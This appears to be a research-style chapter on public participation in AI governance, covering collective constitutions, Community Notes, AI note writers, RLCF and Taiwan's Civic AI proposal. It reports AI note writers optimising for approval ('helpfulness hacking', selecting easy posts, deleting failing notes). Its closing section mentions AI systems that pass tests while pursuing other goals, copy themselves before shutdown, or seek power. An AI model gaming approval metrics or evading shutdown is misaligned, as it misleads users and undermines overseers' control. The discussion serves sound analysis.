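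### Which public?

In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project argues that the public needs a say because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. That argument supports including everyone the technology affects, but Anthropic asked only Americans, partly because several team members lived in the United States and knew it well. Huang and colleagues do not present the results as the will of the American public, let alone the world's. OpenAI's sample was more international but excluded people who could not read English.

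Even with a larger sample, someone would have to decide who belongs in it. One option is to give every person an equal chance of selection, but then a group that makes up 1 percent of the population gets about ten places in a sample of 1,000, even if the rule in question matters far more to them than to anyone else. Bao and colleagues instead define legitimate stakeholders as the groups whose welfare, rights, professional role or duties a system's decision materially affects. This would give disabled users a strong claim to a say in rules on accessibility. The definition also admits authorities and experts, and it does not determine how many votes each group should have, which the food charity's stakeholders in Pittsburgh decided for themselves.

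Different countries could also have different rules. OpenAI suggests it might one day offer several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. That would reduce the need for a single global compromise on matters such as tone or profanity. Separate defaults work less well for political persuasion, because one person's preferred setting can affect elections for everyone else.

### Does input count if the company can ignore it?

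Huang and colleagues defend their method with an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Because people disagree about morality, he argues, developers should look for principles that people widely accept as fair, using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. In Polis, every participant had the same opportunity to propose and vote. People who lose under such a procedure may still accept the result.

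The argument supports equality among the participants but doesn't address their relationship with the company. Anthropic chose the question, the sample and the cut-off, and OpenAI also chose which results to accept. Both exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Huang and colleagues also warn that public input into a model's principles could distract from the fact that the public has no part in other decisions, such as how a company governs itself. For example, a participant could help decide how polite a chatbot is but have no say in whether the company releases it.

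The company should arguably keep some discretion, because it is responsible for what its product does and 1,000 people who spend an hour or two on a task may overlook a serious danger. But that possibility does not justify making the company the only judge of what is dangerous. OpenAI could commit in advance to publishing each proposal with its level of support and to giving reasons for every refusal. Participants or an independent panel could then judge those reasons. They would not have a veto, but it would be harder for OpenAI to keep only the convenient suggestions.

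Allen and colleagues discuss a stricter form of enforcement, borrowed from cryptocurrency projects. A developer would put down a deposit and lose the money if it could not prove that it had trained a model as the community had voted. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for the most advanced models. Cryptocurrency projects also have a mixed record as democracies. In many, votes are proportional to wealth, few people vote, and some sell their votes.

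### Updating the input

A constitution written in 2023 records what people thought then. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks what would have happened if the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in building AI and given it the values of their time. She expects that continuing to use that AI would have held back moral change. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift would prevent this, but it is so expensive that companies might put it off.

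Under her proposal, each update needs little new data. A developer first collects a large set of comparisons and uses it to learn a few basic scoring functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. A short list of weights can then describe each person's preferences, as in the Pittsburgh models, though her program learns what to weigh from the data instead of from interviews. Research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

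When a user asks a question, the chatbot drafts several answers. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a vote determines the winner. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices. Suppose the chatbot drafts one blunt answer and two nearly identical cautious ones. Of 100 jurors, 60 rank both cautious answers above the blunt one, but they split their first choices 31 to 29. The other 40 rank the blunt answer first, so it would win a simple count of first choices. Under instant-runoff voting, the 29 votes pass to the other cautious answer, which wins by 60 to 40.

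Every few years, the developer would ask new participants some of the original questions, estimate their weights and add their models to the jury. The scoring functions would stay the same. Freedman proves a limit on how far the system can lag behind changing values if the jury comes from a moving window of recent participants.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist gives respect for authority a weight of 1.2 and equality a weight of −1.0, while a typical progressive of today gives them −0.4 and 1.2. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 on authority and 0.2 on equality, and a second scores 0.2 on authority and 0.8 on equality. On these two values alone, the traditionalist gives the first answer 0.76 and the second −0.56, while the progressive gives them −0.08 and 0.88. In Freedman's experiments,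 changing the jury's members or the voting rule could change which answer won, so whoever chooses the jury and the rule would have considerable power.

Freedman invented these populations, so the test shows that the method can respond to a change in values, but not that it would track changes in real people's values. The scoring functions are also fixed. If people start to care about something nobody considered when the developer collected the first comparisons, the old functions may be unable to express it in any combination, and repeating the old questions will not reveal it. Participants in a new round would also need to see how the chatbot had behaved since the last one and be able to propose new questions, as they could in Polis.

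## Community Notes: volunteer ratings combined by a formula

Community Notes is a feature of X that lets volunteers, called contributors, attach short corrections or explanations to other people's posts. X, then called Twitter, launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write notes and rate each other's, and a published formula uses the ratings to determine whether each note is shown. X processes new ratings continuously, and its staff do not approve individual notes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI gathered the public's views and then had staff decide what to do with them.

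### How a note reaches the public

To join, a person must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and no record of breaking the rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors have to rate existing notes before they can write their own. A note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source, according to X's developer documentation.

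At first only contributors see the note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can add tags to explain why, such as "incorrect information". The note has the status "needs more ratings" until the formula classifies it as helpful or not helpful. X shows notes classified as helpful to everyone, beneath the post. Later ratings can reverse the decision.

### The formula

A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more contributors. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain how X avoids this. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A program then tries to predict every rating:

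predicted rating = *m* + *l* + *h* + *r* × *n*

Here *m* is a general average for all ratings, and *l* is the rater's leniency, meaning how readily that person calls notes helpful. The note's helpfulness score is *h*, and *r* and *n* are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. The product of *r* and *n* raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

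The program finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, without anyone asking contributors about their politics. People who tend to approve of the same notes therefore end up with similar viewpoint scores. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative scores generally correspond to left-leaning raters and positive scores to right-leaning ones.

The basic rule is to show a note if *h* is above 0.4 and *n* is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). X has added other checks, and in practice a note also needs about ten ratings.

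### A partisan note and a bridging note

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning contributors rate two notes. Their viewpoint scores are −1 and +1, they are equally lenient (*l* = 0), and the general average is 0.2.

| | Left-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Share of all raters | *h* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
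| Bridging note | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

For the partisan note, the formula has to predict 1 for the left (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 for the right (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). It therefore attributes much of the left's approval to shared viewpoint, which leaves the note's helpfulness score too low for X to show it. Both sides like the bridging note equally, so the formula attributes all of their approval to *h* rather than to shared viewpoint.

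In this simplified case, *h* is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2. If another 800 left-leaning people approved of the partisan note, 98 percent of all ratings would be positive, but *h* would stay at 0.3.

But a note does not need a majority on each side. If everyone on the left and 40 percent of the right approved, *h* would be 0.5 and *n* would be −0.3, so the note would pass. Polis, which multiplies the groups' approval rates, would give it only 0.4. X's real program is probably stricter than this example because it is designed to attribute as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint.

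The program also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. If the pull had the same effect as adding three average ratings, the bridging note's score would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58 with 100 ratings. With five ratings, four of them helpful, the score would be 0.6 × 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.38, and X would not show the note yet. The pull protects readers from hasty decisions but delays the display of helpful notes.

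### Accuracy, reposts and delay

The notes that X shows seem fairly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and others found that 97 percent of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study covers only one subject, on which contributors could cite a large body of medical research. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes for its owner, SpaceXAI, so they have an interest in presenting it well.

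Notes also appear to reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues (2025), who found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues (2024), who found that notes reduced spread by an average of 62 percent. In the second study, a note also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

A note cannot undo earlier reposts. If 80 percent of a post's eventual reposts happen before the note appears, a 46 percent cut in the rest prevents only about 9 percent of the total. Researchers who analysed the published data complained that notes appeared too slowly in a comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. They say such criticism led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

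Most notes never appear publicly. In June 2026, X showed 10.4 percent of the notes by human writers that had received at least ten ratings or a final status. It classed another 9 percent as not helpful and left about four-fifths undecided. These figures exclude undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so the share of all human-written notes that appear must be lower still.

Many notes receive few ratings despite the large number of volunteers. Columbia Journalism Review reported in June 2025 that X had more than a million contributors. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, an average of about 71 each. But raters choose what to rate, and they concentrate on posts that many people see. Among the notes still undecided in June 2026, 54 percent had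 fewer than ten ratings.

### True notes that stay hidden

A true note can also fail because one side dislikes it. Suppose a politician makes a false claim about an election, and a contributor corrects it with a link to the official count. If all the left-leaning raters and 10 percent of the right-leaning ones call the note helpful, its score in the simplified example is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, and X keeps it hidden.

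A misleading note attacking the same politician could receive identical ratings. No formula that uses only these ratings can show the true note and hide the misleading one. To separate them, X would need other evidence, such as the judgement of professional fact-checkers, whom many people distrust.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied how the system deals with political divisions in 13 countries. They conclude that it leaves polarising content under-moderated by design, which creates risks during elections. Truong and colleagues found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes. Their result depends on how they modelled the raters, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of real ratings supports it.

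The case for accepting this drawback is that a correction works only if people believe it. Miller and colleagues cite Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), who found that people trusted generic misinformation warnings less than notes that explained the problem. If X regularly showed notes that one side rejected, that side might stop trusting the rest. This is a reasonable argument for a cautious threshold, but it does little for voters who see the false claim without a correction.

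### Coordinated ratings

In the simplified example, one side's approval is not enough to get a partisan note over the threshold, though its disapproval can push a bridging note below it. If another 80 right-leaning people marked the bridging note as not helpful, the right's approval would fall from 80 to 16 percent and the helpfulness score from 0.6 to 0.28.

Some groups have tried to sway the ratings. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, described a note on a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. X classed the note as helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note down, and within about a day the note had lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests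 that the appeal worked, though other contributors may have rated the note down for their own reasons.

Coordinated raters could also push bad notes into view. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) tested the core formula on past ratings and estimated that coordinated accounts could lift up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The estimate does not count actual attacks. The researchers developed an additional filter to limit such attacks, which X has adopted.

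X also excludes people whose ratings repeatedly disagree with the final decisions. This removes some vandals, but may also remove people who are often right about unpopular notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that once the formula has accounted for viewpoint, it gives every remaining rater equal influence. Their version of the formula is meant to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better. It would also move away from one person, one vote, so contributors might reasonably want a say in whether X adopts it.

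### Notes written by AI

In July 2025 X announced that developers could build AI systems to propose notes, as Social Media Today reported. The first began operating that September. X supplies these systems with posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note. X labels the systems' notes as AI-written, and human contributors still do all the rating.

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher. Raters' tags suggested that they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better.

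X nevertheless showed only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in the share of notes that X would show was too small to rule out chance.

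X's own AI system, the Community Writer, works on a much larger scale. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those X showed, while using 22 percent of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a public note, 42 percent had no note by a human and 30 percent had none by an AI. The number of notes shown daily rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived, though other changes on X may have contributed.

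These results measure approval, not accuracy. Li and colleagues had warned in 2025 about "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong. Raters with a few minutes to spare may not catch a subtle error in a polished note. Li and colleagues also feared that human writers would lose interest if AI wrote most of the notes.

X's rules give developers a strong reason to pursue approval. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

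hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) ÷ all notes

A writer with 15 helpful notes and 5 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10 percent and can usually submit 50 notes a day. At 20 percent, it can submit up to 500. The developer can raise the rate by writing better notes, but also by avoiding posts on which the two sides are unlikely to agree.

The Community Writer already selects posts this way. It uses a model to predict which posts will get a successful note, and it keeps only 17 percent of the largest stream of flagged posts. The full stream included 73 percent of the posts on which a human's note succeeded, while the kept posts included 56 percent. The system also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it may also leave divisive posts with even fewer corrections. Miller and colleagues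 could check this by comparing the posts the system skips with those it keeps.

### Meta's version

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would introduce community notes and end its programme of professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says that the feature now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written". YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar features.

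Replacing fact-checkers with notes is riskier than adding notes to their work. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that contributors tend to build on professional fact-checks when addressing common kinds of misinformation. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, contributors may have fewer to cite.

The Oversight Board also advised Meta on extending notes beyond the United States. It listed conditions to consider in each country, including safeguards under repressive governments. A state that can direct thousands of people to rate notes could hide corrections of its own claims, and it might punish contributors for writing them. The researchers who commented on X's slowness urged openness about data, because they could not have done their analysis without X's public ratings.

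### Is this participation?

In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, contrasts central moderation teams with Community Notes, which Tang calls "far from perfect" but says gives users "auditable, distributed steering power". Volunteers supply every rating, see the result and can change it by rating again, so each note has something close to its own participatory loop.

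Openness gives outsiders some influence too. X publishes the code, notes and ratings, and researchers used them to find weaknesses that the company then tried to fix. In 2018, by contrast, Facebook's users could not see how many points a comment was worth.

But contributors have no vote on the formula. X's staff chose the threshold of 0.4, the penalty for few ratings and the filter for unreliable raters. In its public code repository in 2024, X invited outsiders to suggest alternative algorithms, but not changes to the core one. It also said there that staff developed the code internally and then released it. The company can therefore change which notes appear without asking contributors.

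On Arnstein's ladder, contributors come close to delegated power over individual notes, but they are only informed about the rules and able to comment on them. Many affected people have less influence than contributors do. Someone defamed by a false post has no special standing, and they cannot rate the note if they don't use X.

The helpfulness score has become a metric for AI developers, who tune their systems to raise it and are rewarded by X for a higher hit rate. Volunteers still judge the notes, but software increasingly selects and writes those notes to win their approval. X could give the volunteers more control by publishing proposed changes to the formula, showing which past notes each change would reveal or hide, and letting a representative group of contributors and other users accept or reject the change.

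### Training models on approval across viewpoints

Li and colleagues proposed using the same kind of ratings to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). RLHF usually pools raters' choices. Under RLCF, a reward model would instead predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. A program would calculate the helpfulness score from those predictions, and training would make the model more likely to write notes that score highly.

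Suppose a model writes two drafts, and three-quarters of the raters are left-leaning and the rest right-leaning. For draft A, the reward model predicts an average rating of 0.95 from left-leaning raters and 0.35 from right-leaning raters. For draft B, it predicts 0.75 from both groups. A pooled average favours A, by 0.80 to 0.75. If both groups count equally, as in the simplified example, B wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

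Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize this score could settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding drafts that use a new style or line of research. This would encourage variety, but it would not ensure that the notes are accurate.

Tang would extend RLCF to AI assistants for particular communities. RLCF could discourage an assistant from flattering one political side, because the other side's predicted ratings would fall. It would be less effective against the flattery in the GPT-4o update, since people of every viewpoint may enjoy hearing that their ideas are brilliant. And when someone asks a private question about a relationship, there is no obvious opposing group whose approval the assistant should seek.

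The Community Writer comes closest to a test. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. The whole system performs well, but it also chooses posts carefully, filters drafts and deletes weak notes, and Miller and colleagues do not report how much the extra training added. They let the ordinary Grok model submit a competing note on a random 10 percent of posts, so they may be able to compare it with the further-trained version.

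*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for training on scientific citations. The researchers turned citation data into comparisons between pairs of papers and trained a model on them. A paper can collect many citations from one school of thought while opposing schools ignore it. The experiment therefore tests learning from a community's behaviour, and doesn't test whether rewarding agreement between opponents produces a better model.

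## Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements and the Civic AI proposal

Tang's case for community assistants rests largely on a citizens' assembly that Taiwan held in March 2024, near the end of Tang's time as digital minister. Scammers were running Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated versions of famous people offered investment advice. Tang saw one in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke Mandarin. The government did not want to censor the internet, so it asked several hundred citizens what to do. Tang writes in AI Frontiers that parliament unanimously backed new laws within months and that the scam ads were gone by 2025. Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, now propose governing AI systems in a similar way, which they call Civic AI.

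### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Its members learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Drawing lots helps to avoid what happened at Boston's protest meeting, where the crowd did not resemble the district's families. Organisers usually invite people at random, then pick from those who accept so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region.

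This second step can't correct every bias in who volunteers. If half the population worries about online scams, and worried people are twice as likely to accept the invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Picking the right number of women and pensioners from among them will do little to change that.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes its recruitment in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, has a copy of the message, which invited people to register for an online meeting. Tang has said that thousands volunteered, but the ministry counted 1,760 valid responses, less than 1 percent of the messages. It chose participants to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately through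 companies and social networks. On 23 March, 447 people took part.

Tang says the group also mirrored the population by education and occupation, but the ministry's figures make this doubtful. About 88 percent of participants had a college degree or higher, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 percent of the workforce, which the organisers had aimed to match. People who rarely use computers may be easier to deceive with a fake video, so their underrepresentation matters for this subject.

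### An afternoon of deliberation

Taiwan used deliberative polling, in which people answer the same questions before and after a discussion. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 participants completed both surveys. They watched two short videos and talked online in groups of about ten. Each group then proposed two questions for a panel of experts. Software timed the speakers and transcribed the discussions, and according to The Record it also encouraged quiet participants and muted interruptions.

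Tang says participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could move up. The ministry's report gives more weight to options the organisers had prepared in advance. Participants rated each option from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as support. Most of the options were about "information integrity", the accuracy and reliability of what people see online.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
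|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
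| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The first two rows imply that at least 71 percent of participants agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that the government should. Participants rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between the two, a weakness Boston's survey shared.

The last row is the best evidence that the discussion made a difference. Before the discussion, five in six participants wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms, which is what an ordinary poll would have found. After an afternoon of it, just over half did. The ministry does not explain the fall. Participants may have heard that scammers could exploit the information, or they may have become less sure.

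### How much the assembly shaped the law

In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang says the participants discussed mandatory digital signatures, making platforms liable for investment scams, and slowing connections to TikTok if it did not accept the liability rules. None of these measures appears in the survey results published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The closest item, on fines, concerns the misuse of AI. However, the ministry lists digital signatures for advertisers among the themes of its public consultation, so participants could well have discussed them without voting on them.

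Taiwan had also started to regulate these ads before the assembly met. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), a 2023 law required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators lost patience. In 2024 they told platforms to verify all advertisers and warned Meta of a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply.

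The cabinet had proposed an anti-fraud bill by the time the ministry wrote its report on the assembly, and the report says participants' views were in line with the bill. The assembly may have changed the bill, made it easier for parliament to pass, or endorsed what officials already intended to do. A draft from before 23 March would help to tell these possibilities apart. Singapore also requires verification, so a government can probably arrive at such a rule without an assembly like Taiwan's.

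### Whether the scam ads disappeared

The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam ads by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent over about a year. Tang's statement that the ads were "gone" is too strong, since some remained even by these figures, which come from the body responsible for the policy. The ministry also fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations of the law in 2025.

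Meta's own tests found a much smaller effect, with verification immediately reducing scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it. If verification removed 29 percent of Taiwan's scam ads, other measures would have had to remove 94 percent of the rest to produce the ministry's result. That is possible, because Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a portal for citizens to report fraud, and worked with private companies to detect it. But the two figures may not be comparable, because Meta measured the immediate effect on scam ads in general, while the ministry reported on two types over a longer period.

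Some of the fall might have happened without Taiwan's law. Meta says user reports of scams halved worldwide over the year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of Reuters articles, describes a campaign against fraudulent advertisers in China, whose victims included shoppers in Taiwan. Meta cut banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of its Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024, but the share was back to about 16 percent by mid-2025, so this campaign does not explain a lasting fall well. Meta also decided in October 2024 to concentrate on countries where it expected regulation soon. If Taiwan benefited from that decision, part of the fall may have come from the threat of the law rather than from verification.

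Scam counts can also be misleading. In Japan, Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches as regulators in its public ad library and deleted the scams they found. This made fraud harder for regulators to find, and Meta later used the method in several other countries. Meta says it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the search results. Reuters does not name Taiwan among those countries, and Taiwan's scanning system may be harder to influence this way. Still, an independent count would be better evidence than either the ministry's or Meta's.

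A reporter writing in the Taipei Times (2025) tested the barrier by trying to buy fake scam ads. Meta's system would not let the ads run in Taiwan or Singapore, though it did allow them in the United States, Britain and India. This supports the claim that verification stops some scammers, but it doesn't show how many verified advertisers still run scams.

### Governing a platform without changing its objective

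The assembly and the laws dealt with what platforms must do, but did not change what Meta's advertising system optimises for. When Taiwan blocked scam ads, the system showed them to more people elsewhere. Suppose a scammer splits $100 equally across five countries, including Taiwan. If Taiwan blocks the ad and the system moves the money, each of the other four countries receives $25 worth of advertising instead of $20. This makes Taiwan safer but leaves the total amount of scam advertising unchanged.

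Meta's staff noticed this and wrote in March 2025 that the harm would move with the revenue. Taiwan's rule therefore also affected people in those countries, but a lottery of Taiwanese phone numbers could not select them. Meta's analysts concluded that verification would reduce overall fraud only if every country enforced it.

Drawing on the assembly, Tang argues that a society has to decide how to balance protection from fraud against freedom of expression, and that the right balance depends on its history and circumstances. In Tang's view, a few researchers at AI companies cannot make such judgements for everyone, so the people affected should have continuing power to steer AI systems.

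The Taiwanese case gives some support to the first part of this argument, because the participants weighed a conflict of values and some changed their minds. It offers less help with the second. Regulators can check whether an advertiser has proved its identity and fine a platform each time it fails, but it is harder to check whether a chatbot respects a community's idea of honest advice. Meta also obeyed because disobedience would have cost more than its profits, whereas much of what Tang recommends for AI companies depends on openness and competition. Tang wants developers to publish the rules for their models and let a model cite the rule behind an answer. Laws such as Utah's Digital Choice Act would make it easier for users to take their data to a competitor, which could help them leave a harmful service but could also help them leave an honest chatbot for one that flatters them.

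### Care ethics and the six practices

Civic AI takes its philosophy from Joan Tronto, a leading care ethics writer and professor at the University of Minnesota. Care ethics judges conduct by how well people notice and respond to each other's needs within particular relationships. Tronto argues that public life has wrongly treated care as a private matter. In *6-Pack of Care* (2025), an episode of the podcast Accelerating AI Ethics, Tang contrasts care ethics with ethics that judges actions by their outcomes. A social media algorithm, for example, may succeed in maximising engagement while damaging the relationships between its users.

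Tang's second objection also applies to ethics based on universal rules. An AI system may act thousands of times faster than a person, so people cannot easily foresee its effects or interpret its rules before it acts again. Tang compares this with gardening, where a good gardener works at the speed of the plants. The comparison explains why an AI system should sometimes wait for people, but it is less convincing as an argument against judging actions by their outcomes, because broken relationships and lost control can count as bad outcomes too.

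Green has experience of co-production in British social care, in which people who use services design solutions with providers and policymakers. One such group worked out what responsible use of AI in care should mean. The technology companies in it then wrote a pledge, which other companies are now signing. Green says the group did this mostly without AI.

The proposal's six practices, which Tang and Green call the "6-Pack of Care", begin with Tronto's phases of care and add a sixth. The project's website, Civic AI, describes them as follows:

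| Practice | Phase of care | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Listen to people first, and use bridging to find what different groups share |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | Make commitments with deadlines and money held in escrow |
| Competence | Care-giving | Work openly, get quick feedback and stop automatically if something goes wrong |
| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Let the community write the tests, and answer anyone who challenges a result |
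| Solidarity | Caring with | Let people move their data, and share safety tools |
| Symbiosis | Added by Tang and Green | Keep systems local, temporary and limited |

Tang illustrates the first practice with a city that launches a chatbot to help flood victims apply for emergency cash. People can send voice notes or text, or visit a kiosk. The team sorts their needs and keeps disagreements visible, such as those that arise because renters and homeowners have different documents to prove a loss. Everyone receives a link that shows how the team used their words and lets them object if they meant something else.

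Under the other practices, the city might then promise to pay approved applicants within ten days and lose a deposit if it missed that deadline. Renters could write test cases for the chatbot, and the city could set it to switch off automatically if it began rejecting valid applications.

Tang and Green call this approach alignment-by-process. The community keeps identifying needs, obtaining commitments, checking how the system performs and asking for changes, rather than relying on a developer to put the right values into the system once and for all. They argue that a system cannot learn what people ought to value just by observing their behavior. Their process starts from an existing commitment to democracy, and the people concerned help work out the details.

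This comes close to the participatory loop, with more attention to enforcement. Taiwan's assembly was only one round. For a second round, the ministry could have shown participants the new law's results, including the ads that moved abroad, and asked what to change. It did say it would hold similar events.

### Small systems with limits

Tang's model for the sixth practice is the *kami*, which in Japan's Shinto tradition is the spirit of a particular place. The spirit of a river looks after the river and does not seek to run the forest. An AI system built on this idea would serve one community or purpose. It would have a fixed budget of computing power and money, and would shut down on a set date unless people renewed it. Extending its remit would require new democratic approval. Systems with overlapping responsibilities would coordinate through shared rules, perhaps with a larger system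 convening them temporarily. The Civic AI website acknowledges that developers would have to engineer these limits deliberately.

Tang gave an example in an interview for the podcast Digital Keywords in June 2026. Tang's father had been unwell and had started talking to ChatGPT after midnight. With both parents' consent, Tang set up a different assistant on a computer at home. Tang's mother chose its purpose, which was to reduce the father's dependence on screens and help him restore his relationships with people. When the assistant behaved badly, the family could correct it within a minute. Tang says the father felt calmer after two or three months.

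The story shows why local control can be useful, since the family did not have to wait for a company to release a better model. But it is very limited evidence, because it concerns one person, his health or the season may have contributed, and Tang designed the system and reported the result. The family could also agree on what he needed, which is much easier than agreeing on a chatbot for a city.

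### When does a measure become a target?

The Civic AI website says an AI system's success "isn't measured by a score" but by the health of relationships. It also offers "metrics for each pack". Tang has proposed further measures, including how quickly bridging notes arrive, how much they reduce polarisation, how often a model's answers cite the rules behind them and how freely users can switch services.

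These statements are compatible if people use the numbers to decide when to investigate. A number becomes a target once someone changes the system to raise it or earns a reward when it rises. Suppose a city surveys residents each year about their trust in the flood chatbot and calls a meeting to find out why if the score falls. Goodhart's law applies if the supplier instead keeps its contract only while trust stays above 70 percent. The survey question is the same, but the supplier now has a reason to make the chatbot more pleasant or to steer dissatisfied people away from the survey.

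The second practice makes this hard to avoid. Tang and Green want commitments to have financial consequences, so somebody has to decide when a developer has broken one. If the decision depends on a metric, the developer will aim at the metric. A panel of residents could decide instead, but then the developer has a reason to please the panel.

In the *Digital Keywords* interview, Tang described how a metric meant to help repair social media went wrong. It measured how much people attacked each other. Feeds then showed people more of what they already agreed with, which reduced the visible fighting but left society more divided. A measure of healthy relationships could fail in the same way if an assistant avoided conflict by discouraging complaints.

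In the podcast with Green, Tang says that if people must optimise something, it should be "civic muscle", their ability to decide things together. One possible measure comes from Taiwan's assembly, where the share of participants who thought their opinion mattered in their community rose from 43.5 to 60.8 percent. But an organiser could raise that number by praising participants without giving them any influence over the law. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping such measures out of training, checking them against independent evidence and letting the community replace them. People could still game the measures, and the community would need enough time and information to notice.

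### Whether limited systems can survive

Some people who worry about AI systems far more capable than humans doubt that the proposal addresses the main danger, because it seems to assume that the systems already do what people ask. A community can write excellent tests and still lose control of a system that passes them while pursuing some other goal, and a shutdown date doesn't protect anyone if the system can copy itself to another computer first.

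Tang replies that there are two problems, making one system serve the people responsible for it (vertical alignment) and preventing conflict between many such systems (horizontal alignment). An AI system that served a tax-software company might help it lobby to keep tax returns complicated. The company would still control the system, but the public would be worse off. Civic AI mainly addresses the horizontal problem, and *Civic AI*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the proposal as an addition to existing safety work.

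This answers the charge that the proposal has no purpose, but the proposal still depends on someone else solving the vertical problem. Tang does claim some protection against systems that seek power, because limits on their scope and resources would make it harder for them to act. Those limits would have to hold against the system itself as well as outside attackers.

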